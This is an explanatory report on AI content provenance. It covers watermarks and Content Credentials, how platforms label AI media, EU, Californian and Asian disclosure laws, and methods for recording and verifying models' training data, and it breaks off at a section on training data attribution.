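Young and colleagues exclude fingerprints from the high-confidence group because fingerprints can match by accident, can be attacked and need human review. This rule seems stricter than necessary when a fingerprint search finds a stored manifest whose hash matches the file exactly. They still give such a match the lowest confidence, but an exact hash match is equally strong evidence however the checker found the manifest.

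They also exclude files signed by ordinary offline devices, because the owner may be able to alter the signing program or misuse its key. Secure hardware that isolates the signing program would help. Current phones come fairly close to this, but personal computers would need major changes. Requiring an online service isn't a good answer, because the people who most need to prove that their footage is real may have no internet access.

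The study recommends that public tools show only high-confidence results, or at least distinguish them clearly from weaker ones, and that forensic investigators get access to the rest. This would prevent many misunderstandings, but hiding weaker results would also keep members of the public from learning that an edited picture contained a watermark, which they might reasonably want to know.

Microsoft's procedure would miss the contradiction that Nemecek and colleagues created. If the misleading manifest came from a trusted signer, the checker would stop at the first step without looking for the watermark. The 60 combinations don't include a valid manifest alongside a watermark that leads to a different record, though Young and colleagues say their list isn't exhaustive. Stopping early is reasonable when one honest provider adds both marks, but a checker should look for both when several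 parties have handled the file.

### Reversal attacks

Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" for attacks that make real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real. They describe hypothetical scenarios and don't measure how many people would be deceived.

To discredit a real photograph, an attacker can make a trivial change to it with an AI tool, which then adds an accurate record that AI edited the picture. A checker that reports only "AI-generated or modified" leads viewers to dismiss the whole scene, although every technical signal is correct. The study proposes showing viewers which part changed, along with a small copy of the original. An attacker can also generate a close imitation of a real picture and cite the imitation's accurate "AI" result as a reason to doubt the original.

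An attacker can remove the marks from an AI-generated picture and use a stolen certificate to sign a claim that a camera took it. Validators can reject the picture only if someone has reported the theft and the validators' information is up to date.

### One image, two answers

Suppose a newspaper receives a picture of a flooded hospital ward. The picture has a valid credential from a photo-editing program, which lists a crop and a colour correction, with no mention of AI. But a watermark detector reports an AI company's mark.

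The examiner can work out something about the order of events. If the credential's hash covers the pixels and still matches, nobody has changed them since signing, so the watermark was already there when the editing program signed the file. That leaves several explanations:

- An AI model generated the whole picture, and the credential omits this.
- The photograph is real, but someone used AI to retouch part of it before the final edit.
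- Someone forged the watermark on a real photograph to discredit it, then signed the result.
- The detector made a mistake.

The last explanation can be more likely than it sounds. Suppose the newspaper checks 10,000 pictures with valid credentials, and five are AI-generated pictures with misleading records. A detector that catches all five and has a false positive rate of 0.1% will also flag about ten pictures with accurate records, so about two thirds of the apparent contradictions will be false alarms. If the false positive rate were much lower, nearly all the apparent contradictions would be real.

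The examiner can say that the signed file is intact, that its history records no use of AI, and that a detector found a mark suggesting AI was involved. The examiner can also fairly call the history unreliable on this point until someone explains the conflict, but can't yet say that the whole picture is synthetic, that the flood never happened, or that the person who sent the picture lied. If the credential had recorded that a camera took the picture, the conflict would be more direct, but the same explanations would remain possible.

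Jia and colleagues recommend recording a conflict as a separate result, instead of accepting whichever signal has the higher score. The examiner can then ask the photographer for the original file and any earlier manifests, check whether the signer's certificate has been revoked, and ask the AI company whether its records contain the picture. An original camera file that shows the same flood would suggest retouching, forgery or a detector error. A matching output in the company's records, made from a text prompt alone, would be strong evidence that the whole scene was synthetic.

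## Do the marks reach the public, and what does the law require?

Few people run a validator or a watermark detector on what they see online, so they usually learn that a picture came from an AI model only if the platform labels it. Whether the platform does so depends on what happened to the file beforehand.

### From the generator to the viewer

Suppose the hospital's press office posts its AI-generated illustration on a social network.

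1. The AI service adds a watermark, signs a Content Credential and stores it in the file's metadata, the data that accompanies the pixels.
2. The employee saves the picture and uploads it. Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, found that even saving an AI-generated video on a laptop first could lose the metadata that many platforms rely on.
3. The platform's software checks the upload for any marks it can read.
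4. The platform makes its own, smaller copy, which no longer matches the credential, and usually discards the credential anyway to save bandwidth and protect privacy.
5. If the software found a mark in step 3, the platform may show a label, put the information in a menu or keep it for internal use.

A platform could preserve the history by signing the new copy and naming the upload as its parent. The watermark usually survives the copying, but it helps only if the platform has the detector from the provider that applied it.

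Viewers see a label on an AI-generated picture only if marking, saving, reading and display all work. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, viewers would see a label on about 41% ($0.8^4$) of these pictures.

### What the platforms promise

YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI content. *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (YouTube, 2026) announced in May that YouTube would also add labels itself when its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use. The label appears directly below long videos and is overlaid on short ones. For animation and slight alterations, viewers have to open the description to see it. In October YouTube began labelling songs made mainly with AI (Hutchinson, *YouTube labels AI-generated music*, 2026).

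Creators can usually correct a mistaken label, but according to the May announcement, they can't if the file's C2PA metadata describes it as fully AI-generated. YouTube's help page *Disclosing use of GenAI content* extends this exception to any content with C2PA metadata. Taken literally, that could prevent creators from removing an AI label from genuine footage shot on a camera that signs its files, so the narrower rule makes more sense.

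Meta adds an "AI info" label when it detects industry-standard marks or when users disclose AI use, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*. If the marks indicate that AI only modified the content, Meta puts the information in a menu instead of labelling the post itself.

TikTok uses Content Credentials, its own detection models and disclosure by creators to label AI-generated content. Because labels can disappear when someone edits a video elsewhere and uploads it again, TikTok (2025) also decided to mark content from its own AI tools with a watermark that only TikTok can read. By July 2026 TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion items, according to C2PA (2026). That figure doesn't show how many AI-generated items TikTok missed.

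X was still developing its labels in November 2026. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the labels will explain why X's automated system flagged a post, which should make mistakes easier to challenge.

### What happened when journalists tried it

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes uploading one clip from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to eight platforms. All eight removed the clip's Content Credential. Only YouTube showed any notice, and viewers had to open the description to find it. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI.

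Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published a larger test in October 2025. Over three weeks, it put 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, worked out why many labels were still missing:

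| Platform | Share labelled | What IPTC found |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Recognised Google's and OpenAI's files but not Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | Recognised Meta's and OpenAI's files but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | Recognised all of OpenAI's files but missed Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed Meta's files |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Seemed to ignore C2PA metadata |

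The main problem was incompatible formats. OpenAI and Google recorded the use of AI in C2PA manifests but followed different versions of the specification. Meta used an older metadata field that IPTC maintains. LinkedIn read only C2PA manifests, and Instagram apparently read only the older field. IPTC recommends that generators write both. This would favour its own format, but it also seems an easy fix.

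These tests were relatively favourable to the platforms, because the files came from large companies that had promised to mark them, and the testers weren't trying to deceive anyone.

### How many generators add a mark?

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators before EU law required marking. The researchers made at least two pictures with each, one of "A PhD student" and one fake news photograph, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then inspected the metadata, ran the publicly available watermark detectors and read each system's documentation.

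| Mark | Systems out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Any machine-readable mark | 19 (38%) |
| Metadata that discloses AI | 12, of which 5 used C2PA |
| Invisible watermark | 8 |
| Visible label on the picture | 9 (18%) |

The 38% includes five systems where the researchers found a watermark in only some of the pictures, but they could also have missed undocumented private watermarks. Five of the nine systems with visible labels let users remove them, in some cases by paying for a subscription.

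Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models marked their pictures, compared with 11 of the other 40 systems. Marks often disappeared between the model's developer and the app built on the model. Six systems had a watermark that their providers didn't disclose. The researchers found it with software used in popular open models from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. Many other apps that used those developers' models had no detectable watermark.

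### Article 50 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act now makes marking compulsory. Its Article 50 gives different duties to providers and deployers:

- Providers must mark AI-generated images, sound, video and text in a machine-readable form and make them detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible".
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made images, sound or video that resemble real people, places, objects or events and would falsely appear authentic.
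- Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The provider of the hospital's model therefore has to mark the discharge letters, but the hospital doesn't have to put a visible AI label on a private letter. The hospital could well need a label for a realistic AI picture of its wards in a public leaflet.

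These duties began on 2 August 2026. An amendment gave providers until 2 December to start marking the output of systems already on the market, as the law firm Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains. Deployers got no extension. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The rules leave some gaps. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that Article 50 covers AI systems, such as apps and websites, but not the models inside them. A developer who only publishes weights has no duty to mark anything, whereas someone who builds an app on those weights does, even if the app is free and open source. It isn't always clear who counts as the app's builder, for example when the model hub Hugging Face supplies a ready-made interface for someone else's model. People who use an AI tool privately have no duties under the article, nor do platforms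 that pass on what they post.

### The Code of Practice

Article 50 doesn't specify which marks to use. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which the European Commission published on 10 June, sets out a voluntary way to comply. The Commission concluded on 8 July that the Code adequately covers the legal duties, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, but a company that doesn't sign has to justify its own methods to the authorities case by case.

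Images, sound, video and text inside files such as PDFs need two marks: signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Very short text is exempt. Providers may also keep fingerprints or logs of their outputs, but these are not enough by themselves. Signatories must try to preserve metadata marks on files that users give to their systems.

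**Detection.** Each signatory must provide a free detector for its own marks, and must open it to the general public if the public may see the content. A signatory may restrict its detector for plain-text watermarks to experts such as journalists, researchers and regulators, because the results are less reliable. The detector must show whether each result is based on metadata, a watermark or something else. Signatories don't have to offer detectors that work without a mark, because Bontcheva and colleagues judged such methods too immature to meet the legal standard.

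**Robustness.** In combination, the marks must survive ordinary processing, including compression, screenshots, cropping, printing and scanning, and filming a screen. For text, this also includes paraphrase and repeated translation. Signatories must also test their marks against deliberate removal and copying. The Code sets no minimum detection rate, and companies can test against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist.

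The requirement for text is hard to meet with current technology. Anthropic signed the Code, although paraphrase or translation may erase Claude's watermark. It can still comply because the Code requires robustness only "to the extent technically feasible", so compliance doesn't guarantee that the marks survive every alteration on the list.

**Interoperability.** Someone with an unlabelled picture may now have to try one company's detector after another. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together. They can use a standard method for passing queries between detectors, a publicly readable signal in the content that identifies the right detector, or a shared detector, or they can propose an equally good alternative.

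This would help journalists a good deal, but it won't show labels to everyone else. The Code encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata marks but doesn't require it, so a company can comply as a provider even if its social network discards them.

**Visible labels.** Deployers who sign the Code of Practice must place a label where people will notice it immediately, and must normally embed it in the content. An embedded label doesn't depend on the platform's software. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, notes that artistic and satirical works can use labels that don't spoil the work.

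By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed at least one part of the Code, according to the European Commission (2026). The 103 signatories of the providers' part included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Adobe, Amazon, Midjourney, TikTok and xAI were not on the list, but any of their systems covered by Article 50 must still comply with it.

### Are the detectors available?

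In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 large providers of AI image, video and sound tools. Seven providers appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the detectors from the other providers recognised every test image from its own company's generator. The European deadline for older systems was still months away, but a similar Californian law already applied. Google has since opened its SynthID Detector to everyone, so availability may have improved.

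### California's rules for the whole chain

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. It covers images, video and sound, but not text. A second law, AB 853, which the governor signed in October 2025, added duties for platforms and device makers.

| Who | Starting date in AB 853 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Providers with more than 1 million monthly users | 2 August 2026 | Add a hidden mark, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detector |
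| Platforms with more than 2 million monthly users | 1 January 2027 | Check for standard provenance data, show users what it indicates, and avoid knowingly removing it |
| Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | 1 January 2028, for newly produced devices | Let users record provenance, with the setting on by default |

The duty on platforms addresses the failure that The Washington Post found, where a signed file lost its credential on upload. It should also help with labelling, although it won't reveal AI content that arrives without a mark. The duty on device makers should eventually give more photographers a way to provide evidence that their pictures are genuine.

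### Are the marks "extraordinarily difficult to remove"?

The California law requires marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. Content Credentials alone fall far short of this standard, since ordinary uploading removes them. Visible marks aren't much better. Within weeks of the Sora app's launch, The Washington Post found online services that removed the app's logo.

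Invisible watermarks do best, and Google's SynthID watermark held up well against ordinary edits in the company's own tests. But Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping, according to a July 2026 Reuters analysis described by the EBU, an association of public broadcasters. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal.

Determined attackers can remove many invisible marks by redrawing the picture with a generative model. The phrase is therefore a fair description of a good watermark that faces everyday editing, but not of any current mark that faces a skilled attacker. The law is possible to obey only because it makes an exception for technical feasibility. IPTC (2026) similarly concludes that no existing method meets all four requirements of Europe's AI Act.

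### China, India and South Korea

China has required both visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated content since September 2025. Platforms must check uploads and publicly label them as AI-generated if the metadata records this, possibly AI-generated if the uploader declares it, or suspected of being AI-generated if the platform itself detects signs of it. This is more informative than a single "AI" label because viewers can tell how strong the evidence is.

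India amended its internet rules in February 2026 to require companies that offer AI tools to label synthetic media and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata. Large social networks must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and take steps to check the answer. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires AI companies to disclose when content is AI-generated and to give clearer notices for realistic deepfakes.

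### What people infer from a label

The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that in tests of the EU's new labelling icons across several member states, versions with an explicit word such as "modified" were significantly clearer and easier to notice. The Washington Post cites research by Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage in which labels effectively informed people that content was fake.

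Knowing that a video is fake may not stop it from influencing people. Particle News summarises a study in *Communications Psychology* in which participants still relied on a deepfake confession after the researchers had told them it was fabricated.

Labels can also make people doubt accurate content. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate and people less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of a "false" label. Participants tended to assume that AI had written the whole headline without human supervision, which suggests that a press office that used AI only to tidy its wording could lose some trust unfairly.

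The effect on unlabelled content may matter more, given how much the platforms miss. The best evidence comes from warnings about false news. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 people headlines, with warnings on only some of the false ones. Participants rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate than a control group did, apparently because they assumed someone had checked them. If AI labels work the same way, a platform that labels a third of its AI pictures could make the rest more convincing.

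In a second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues also marked some true headlines as verified, and the effect disappeared. Labels for authenticated camera footage might similarly stop viewers from assuming that every unlabelled picture had passed a check. But they could also make viewers more suspicious of genuine unsigned footage, a risk that worries Young and colleagues.

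## How are training data recorded and the record verified?

A watermark or credential can identify the system that produced an image or text, but it doesn't show what data the model was trained on. Developers have to record the training data separately, and outsiders have to decide whether to believe the record.

### What a usable record contains

With a usable record, someone else can find each piece of data, check whether the developer had permission to use it, and repeat the processing. Suppose a hospital publishes a leaflet about wound care on its website, and an AI company downloads it for training. The company's record might look like this:

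| Field | Entry for the leaflet |
|---|---|
| Source | The web address, and the hospital as publisher |
| Date | The day the company downloaded the page |
| Licence | Free to reuse with attribution |
| Consent | No request to AI companies to stay away on that day |
| Filters | Passed the language and duplicate checks |
| Transformations | Removal of menus, pictures and staff names |
| Version | Second release of the dataset |
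| Hash | One for the original page, one for the cleaned text |

Licence and consent are separate fields because a licence sets out what people may do with a text, while a website's owner can also ask AI companies not to collect its pages, and can change that request at any time. The record needs a hash of the text before cleaning and another after, because cleaning changes the text.

Developers told Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023, *The Data Provenance Initiative*) that they also consider who created a dataset and whether others already use it. Both affect how much legal risk a company will accept.

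### From a web page to a training batch

The leaflet passes through several hands before a model trains on it:

1. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages, saves the leaflet with its address and the date.
2. A dataset builder reduces the page to plain text and removes duplicates. This can delete a licence notice at the bottom of the page. If ten websites carry the leaflet, the builder may keep a copy from one that isn't the hospital's.
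3. The builder uploads the dataset to a hub and chooses a licence for the whole collection, although the hospital may still own the rights to the leaflet.
4. Other developers merge the dataset with hundreds more, and cite only the merged collection.
5. Someone asks a language model to turn the leaflet into questions and answers, and adds these to the data.
6. The training program shuffles the documents and groups them into batches. Unless the company saves the order, nobody can later work out which batch contained the leaflet.

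Merging and rewriting damage the record of sources most. Mahari and colleagues found that repeated repackaging often loses the original sources, and their volunteers had to go through about 500 academic papers to recover them. When a model rewrites text, the result is called synthetic data. The new questions may contain the leaflet's facts but none of its sentences, so neither a hash nor a text search can trace them to the hospital. The record can include the name of the model that wrote them, but that model's training data may be secret.

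Panchigar, Rush and Canabarro (2026), in *Sovereign Context Protocol*, propose a server that would release a creator's work only after logging who asked for it, when and on what terms. They tested their software on about 120 made-up items. They accept that it can't stop a company from keeping a copy after its licence expires. It also doesn't cover pages that crawlers take from the open web.

### The Data Provenance Initiative's audit

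The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and legal experts, audited 1,858 text datasets used for fine-tuning in 2023. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model. The auditors looked for the licence that each dataset's creator had chosen and compared it with the licence listed on three popular websites.

| | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
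| No licence listed | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Entry agrees with the audit | 43% | 35% | 54% |
| Entry is too permissive | 29% | 27% | 16% |

Besides wrong licences, the last row includes many datasets for which the site listed no licence and the creator had restricted commercial use. The audit's detailed counts give a better idea of the risk to a company that relies on an entry. Hugging Face listed 462 datasets as open to commercial use. The auditors confirmed this for 176 of them (38%), found no licence for 164, and found a restriction to non-commercial or academic use for the other 122.

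Mahari and colleagues think the main cause is that people assume the licence for a project's code also covers its data. Their own search reduced the share of datasets without a licence to about 30%.

Some of their categories are open to dispute. They counted OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence because the terms forbid using its models' output to build competing models. Those terms may not bind someone who only downloads the data. They also recorded what creators declared without checking whether the creators owned the underlying text.

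The Initiative's later paper *Consent in Crisis* (2024) found that within a year, websites had closed off to crawlers about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web collection. Among the most important and actively maintained sources in C4, the share was at least 28%. The date therefore matters, because a record that shows only today's permissions could make an earlier download look forbidden when it was allowed.

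### Documents, bills of materials and build records

The datasheet, the oldest of the current formats, is a document for people to read. It describes why and how someone made a dataset, what the dataset contains and how it should be used. Mahari and colleagues note that datasheets suit single datasets but are hard to combine when a model uses hundreds. They designed a "Data Provenance Card" that a program can generate, search and merge with other cards.

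An AI bill of materials extends this to the whole system by listing its datasets, models and software in machine-readable form. Two formats that companies already used to list software components now cover AI. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, added models and datasets in 2023, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, did so in 2024. The standards body Ecma International adopted CycloneDX in 2024. ISO adopted an older version of SPDX in 2021, which lacks the fields for AI.

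A bill of materials lists a product's components, while a build record describes how a particular program turned them into the product. Under SLSA, a security framework for software, the build service signs a statement that identifies the source code, the build process and the hash of the result. The Atlas framework applies similar ideas to AI, with datasets and training code as inputs and the model's weights as the result. Developers can also sign the finished weights, but that signature identifies the publisher, not the training data.

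These formats make a record easier to read and harder to alter, but they don't stop a developer from leaving a dataset out of it.

### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the form, which is largely prose and not a machine-readable list. It asks for different amounts of detail about different kinds of data:

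| Kind of data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images or another type |
| Other private datasets | Names only if already public, otherwise a general description |
| Web pages the provider collected | The crawlers, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
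| Users' data | Whether the provider trained on it, and which services it came from |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. Smaller companies only have to list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Providers report the total amount of text as one of three ranges, and the middle range is 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They don't have to reveal the proportions in which they mixed their sources.

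The hospital could easily be missing from such a summary. A company that collected pages from 2 million domains would list only the largest 200,000. Even if the hospital's domain appeared, the list wouldn't show whether the company had used the leaflet. The Commission recommends that providers answer questions about unlisted domains, but they don't have to.

The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026, and the maximum fines are the same as for breaking the Act's marking rules. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the data.

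For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for published summaries in January 2026. They found four, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also graded a similar document for Phi-4 that Microsoft had not labelled as an official summary.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
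| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | B+ | B+ |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | B+ | A |
| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash) | B+ | C+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

The grades measure how well a provider completed the form, not how much the public learned from it. Bria scored well partly because it trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. In the Phi-4 document, Microsoft answered one question about training data by stating that it follows the relevant laws on personal information. The search took place before enforcement began, so the larger companies may have published summaries since.

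California has a similar law, AB 2013. The summaries it requires may give an illustrator a dataset and a collection period to investigate, but not a searchable list of works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). A judge refused to block enforcement of the law against xAI, and on 18 November 2026 the company asked an appeals court to reverse that ruling. The appeals court had not published a decision by 28 November.

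### Trade secrets and rights holders

Developers argue that how they choose, clean and mix their data is a trade secret, and that a detailed list would reveal it to competitors. The AI Act directs the Commission to take this into account, so the template omits the data mix and most details of private deals.

Another objection is that a complete list of copyrighted works is impossible to compile. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes this argument against a different Californian bill, AB 412, on Techdirt's *ai training* page. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of protected works, and some owners register software without making the code public. Mullin is right that a developer can't always tell who owns a text, but the developer can record where it got the text, and owners could then search for their own work.

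Rights holders reply that they can't enforce their rights without knowing who used their work. A recent European case supports them. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and a court in Budapest asked the EU's Court of Justice whether training on the publisher's articles was lawful. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the Court of Justice that the questions about training were hypothetical, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained on those articles. The opinion isn't binding, but it illustrates how a publisher can need a record of the training data to get a ruling on whether the use was legal.

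The trade-secret argument is strongest for the mixing proportions, which a publisher doesn't need. It is weaker for the names of public websites, especially if the provider could answer one owner's question without publishing the full list. The owner would still have to trust the answer, unless someone could check it without seeing all the data.

### Hash commitments and secure hardware

A developer can commit to a dataset without revealing it. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes how to do this with a hash tree. The developer hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. For four documents with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$:

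$$\text{root} = H\big(H(h_1, h_2),\; H(h_3, h_4)\big)$$

The developer signs the root and publishes it. To prove later that the first document was in the dataset, the developer reveals that document, $h_2$ and $H(h_3, h_4)$, and anyone can recompute the root. For a million documents, the proof needs only 20 extra hashes.

This proves that the developer hasn't changed the list since publishing the root, but not that the developer trained a model on the list or used no other data.

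Secure hardware can link the list to a training run. An isolated part of the processor computes hashes of the program and data that it loads, and signs them with a key that the machine's owner can't read. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes this approach as fast, but the verifier has to trust the chip's maker and the design of the isolated part. The signed record, called an attestation, covers only what happened inside the isolated part. If the company had trained the weights on something else before loading them, the attestation would still be valid.

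### Checking parts of the training

A verifier could repeat the whole training run, but this would cost as much as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, defined a cheaper approach that they call proof-of-training-data. A developer should be able to pass the verifier's tests only by truthfully reporting the data behind a set of weights. Their method works as follows:

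1. Before training, the developer hashes every document and combines the hashes with a random number to produce a seed.
2. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one character in one document would change both.
3. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training.
4. The verifier receives the data, code and checkpoints, and recomputes the seed.
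5. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint fits the data that supposedly came just before it, and repeats any suspicious stretch of training.

The test in step 5 works because a model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it. With "loss" for how badly a model with weights $W$ predicts a text, the memorisation of document $d$ is

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen texts} - \text{loss on } d$$

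If $M$ doesn't rise at the right checkpoint, the developer probably skipped the document. Choi and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and on models with up to 1 billion. The new tests took about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting any repeated stretches.

Choi and colleagues could detect even small amounts of skipped data, but undeclared additions were harder. A verifier can't measure how well a model has memorised a document without knowing about that document, so they have to find the altered stretch of training and repeat it. If a run has 1,000 stretches and the developer added secret data to five of them, a verifier who repeats ten at random has only about a 5% chance of finding one of those five. A large addition may cause a visible jump in the weights, but Choi and colleagues accept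 that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or small planted backdoors. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where much of the data is generated during training.

The verifier in this method sees all the confidential material. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes giving the verifier only hashes and running the checks on a group of computers that can't communicate with the outside world or keep any data.

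*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that makes undeclared additions much easier to detect. The software records every update to the weights in a signed chain, with a hash of the batch and short fingerprints of the weights before and after. The fingerprint taken after one update must match the one taken before the next, so a developer can't insert extra training between them. The software also repeats a random 1% of updates to check that the recorded batch produced the recorded change.

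The tests covered models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At the largest size, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The software detected nearly all attempts to add, remove or swap enough data to poison a model.

Tampering that involves a single document is harder to catch. If each altered update has an independent 1% chance of being checked, the software will catch a developer who alters 500 updates more than 99% of the time, but will miss a single altered update 99% of the time. The practical version also runs on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma hide its signing code and assume that the developer can't copy or modify it, which is a large assumption because the developer has full control of the computer.

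### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs, and the verifier doesn't have to trust any hardware. The developer commits to the data and weights, rewrites the training step as a large set of equations, and proves that secret values exist that satisfy them all. The verifier sends random challenges that a dishonest developer would almost certainly fail. One common technique reduces a claim about a sum of $2^n$ terms to $n$ short rounds, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

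Such a proof is quick to check but slow to produce. Xia and colleagues explain that AI chips do low-precision arithmetic, while these proofs need exact calculations with large whole numbers. The proof must also account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion parameters, the program allocated about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and could run only because it handled one layer at a time.

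Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA, a system for proving fine-tuning steps, takes 122 to 249 seconds per step on one data-centre chip, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks. This kind of fine-tuning adjusts only a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model fixed, so proving the training of a large model from scratch would take far more computation.

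Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) claim 17 to 31 seconds per step in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, with a proof that also covers the data's sources, licences and processing. Their figures deserve caution because Xia and colleagues could not find what model size they apply to, and the paper has long passages on unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a finished model performs, which avoids the computation needed to prove its training. The developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. This can confirm a claim about performance, but it doesn't identify the training data.

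| Method | Models tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-training-data (Choi and colleagues) | 70 million to 1 billion parameters | About 1.3% of training, plus repeated stretches |
| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | 100 million to 2 billion | Up to 19% more time |
| Kaizen, a zero-knowledge proof of training | VGG-11, an older image model | About 15 minutes per step |
| VeriLoRA, a zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes per step |
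| zkLLMPoT, a zero-knowledge proof of test results | 1.1 to 13 billion | 41 to 131 seconds for the main parts of one test |

### Why "nothing else" is harder to prove

Training is a chain of steps. If $W_t$ stands for the weights before step $t$ and $B_t$ for the batch, then each step computes $W_{t+1} = f(W_t, B_t)$. The two claims a developer might want to prove about a document $d$ are very different:

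- **The developer used it:** $d$ is in $B_t$ for at least one step $t$.
- **The developer didn't use it:** $d$ is in no batch at any step, and the starting weights $W_0$ don't depend on it either.

The developer can prove the first claim by revealing one batch and proving one step. The second claim requires an account of every step, so a single gap undermines it.

The most obvious gap is training done before the record begins. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer who trains on private data before training on the approved dataset. Generating the starting weights from a public seed rules this out. But fine-tuning starts from an already trained model, so even a perfect proof of fine-tuning doesn't show what data was used earlier. If a company fine-tuned an existing model for the hospital, it could prove which medical letters it had added but not what data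 the original developer had used.

A complete proof from random starting weights would close that gap, but it would still cover only exact texts. If the developer changed one comma in the leaflet, its hash would no longer match. If another model had learned from the leaflet and then written part of the training data, the proof could correctly show that no batch contained the leaflet, even though its content had influenced the trained model. An outsider who suspects this has to look for evidence in the trained model's behaviour.

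## Can an output be traced to the training data behind it?

Suppose the hospital's model writes "Keep the wound dry for 48 hours", and a doctor asks where in the training data this advice came from. The doctor could mean three different things:

- match: which documents contain the same words?
- similarity: which documents resemble the output in wording, topic or structure?
- cause: which documents changed the model so that it wrote this?

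The document that matches an output may be different from the documents that caused it. A hospital's leaflet may contain the exact sentence a model wrote, but if a hundred other pages give the same advice in other words, the model would probably have written it without the leaflet. Training data attribution means finding the causes, but in practice people often settle for a match or a resemblance, because both are much easier to find.

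### Searching for matching or similar text

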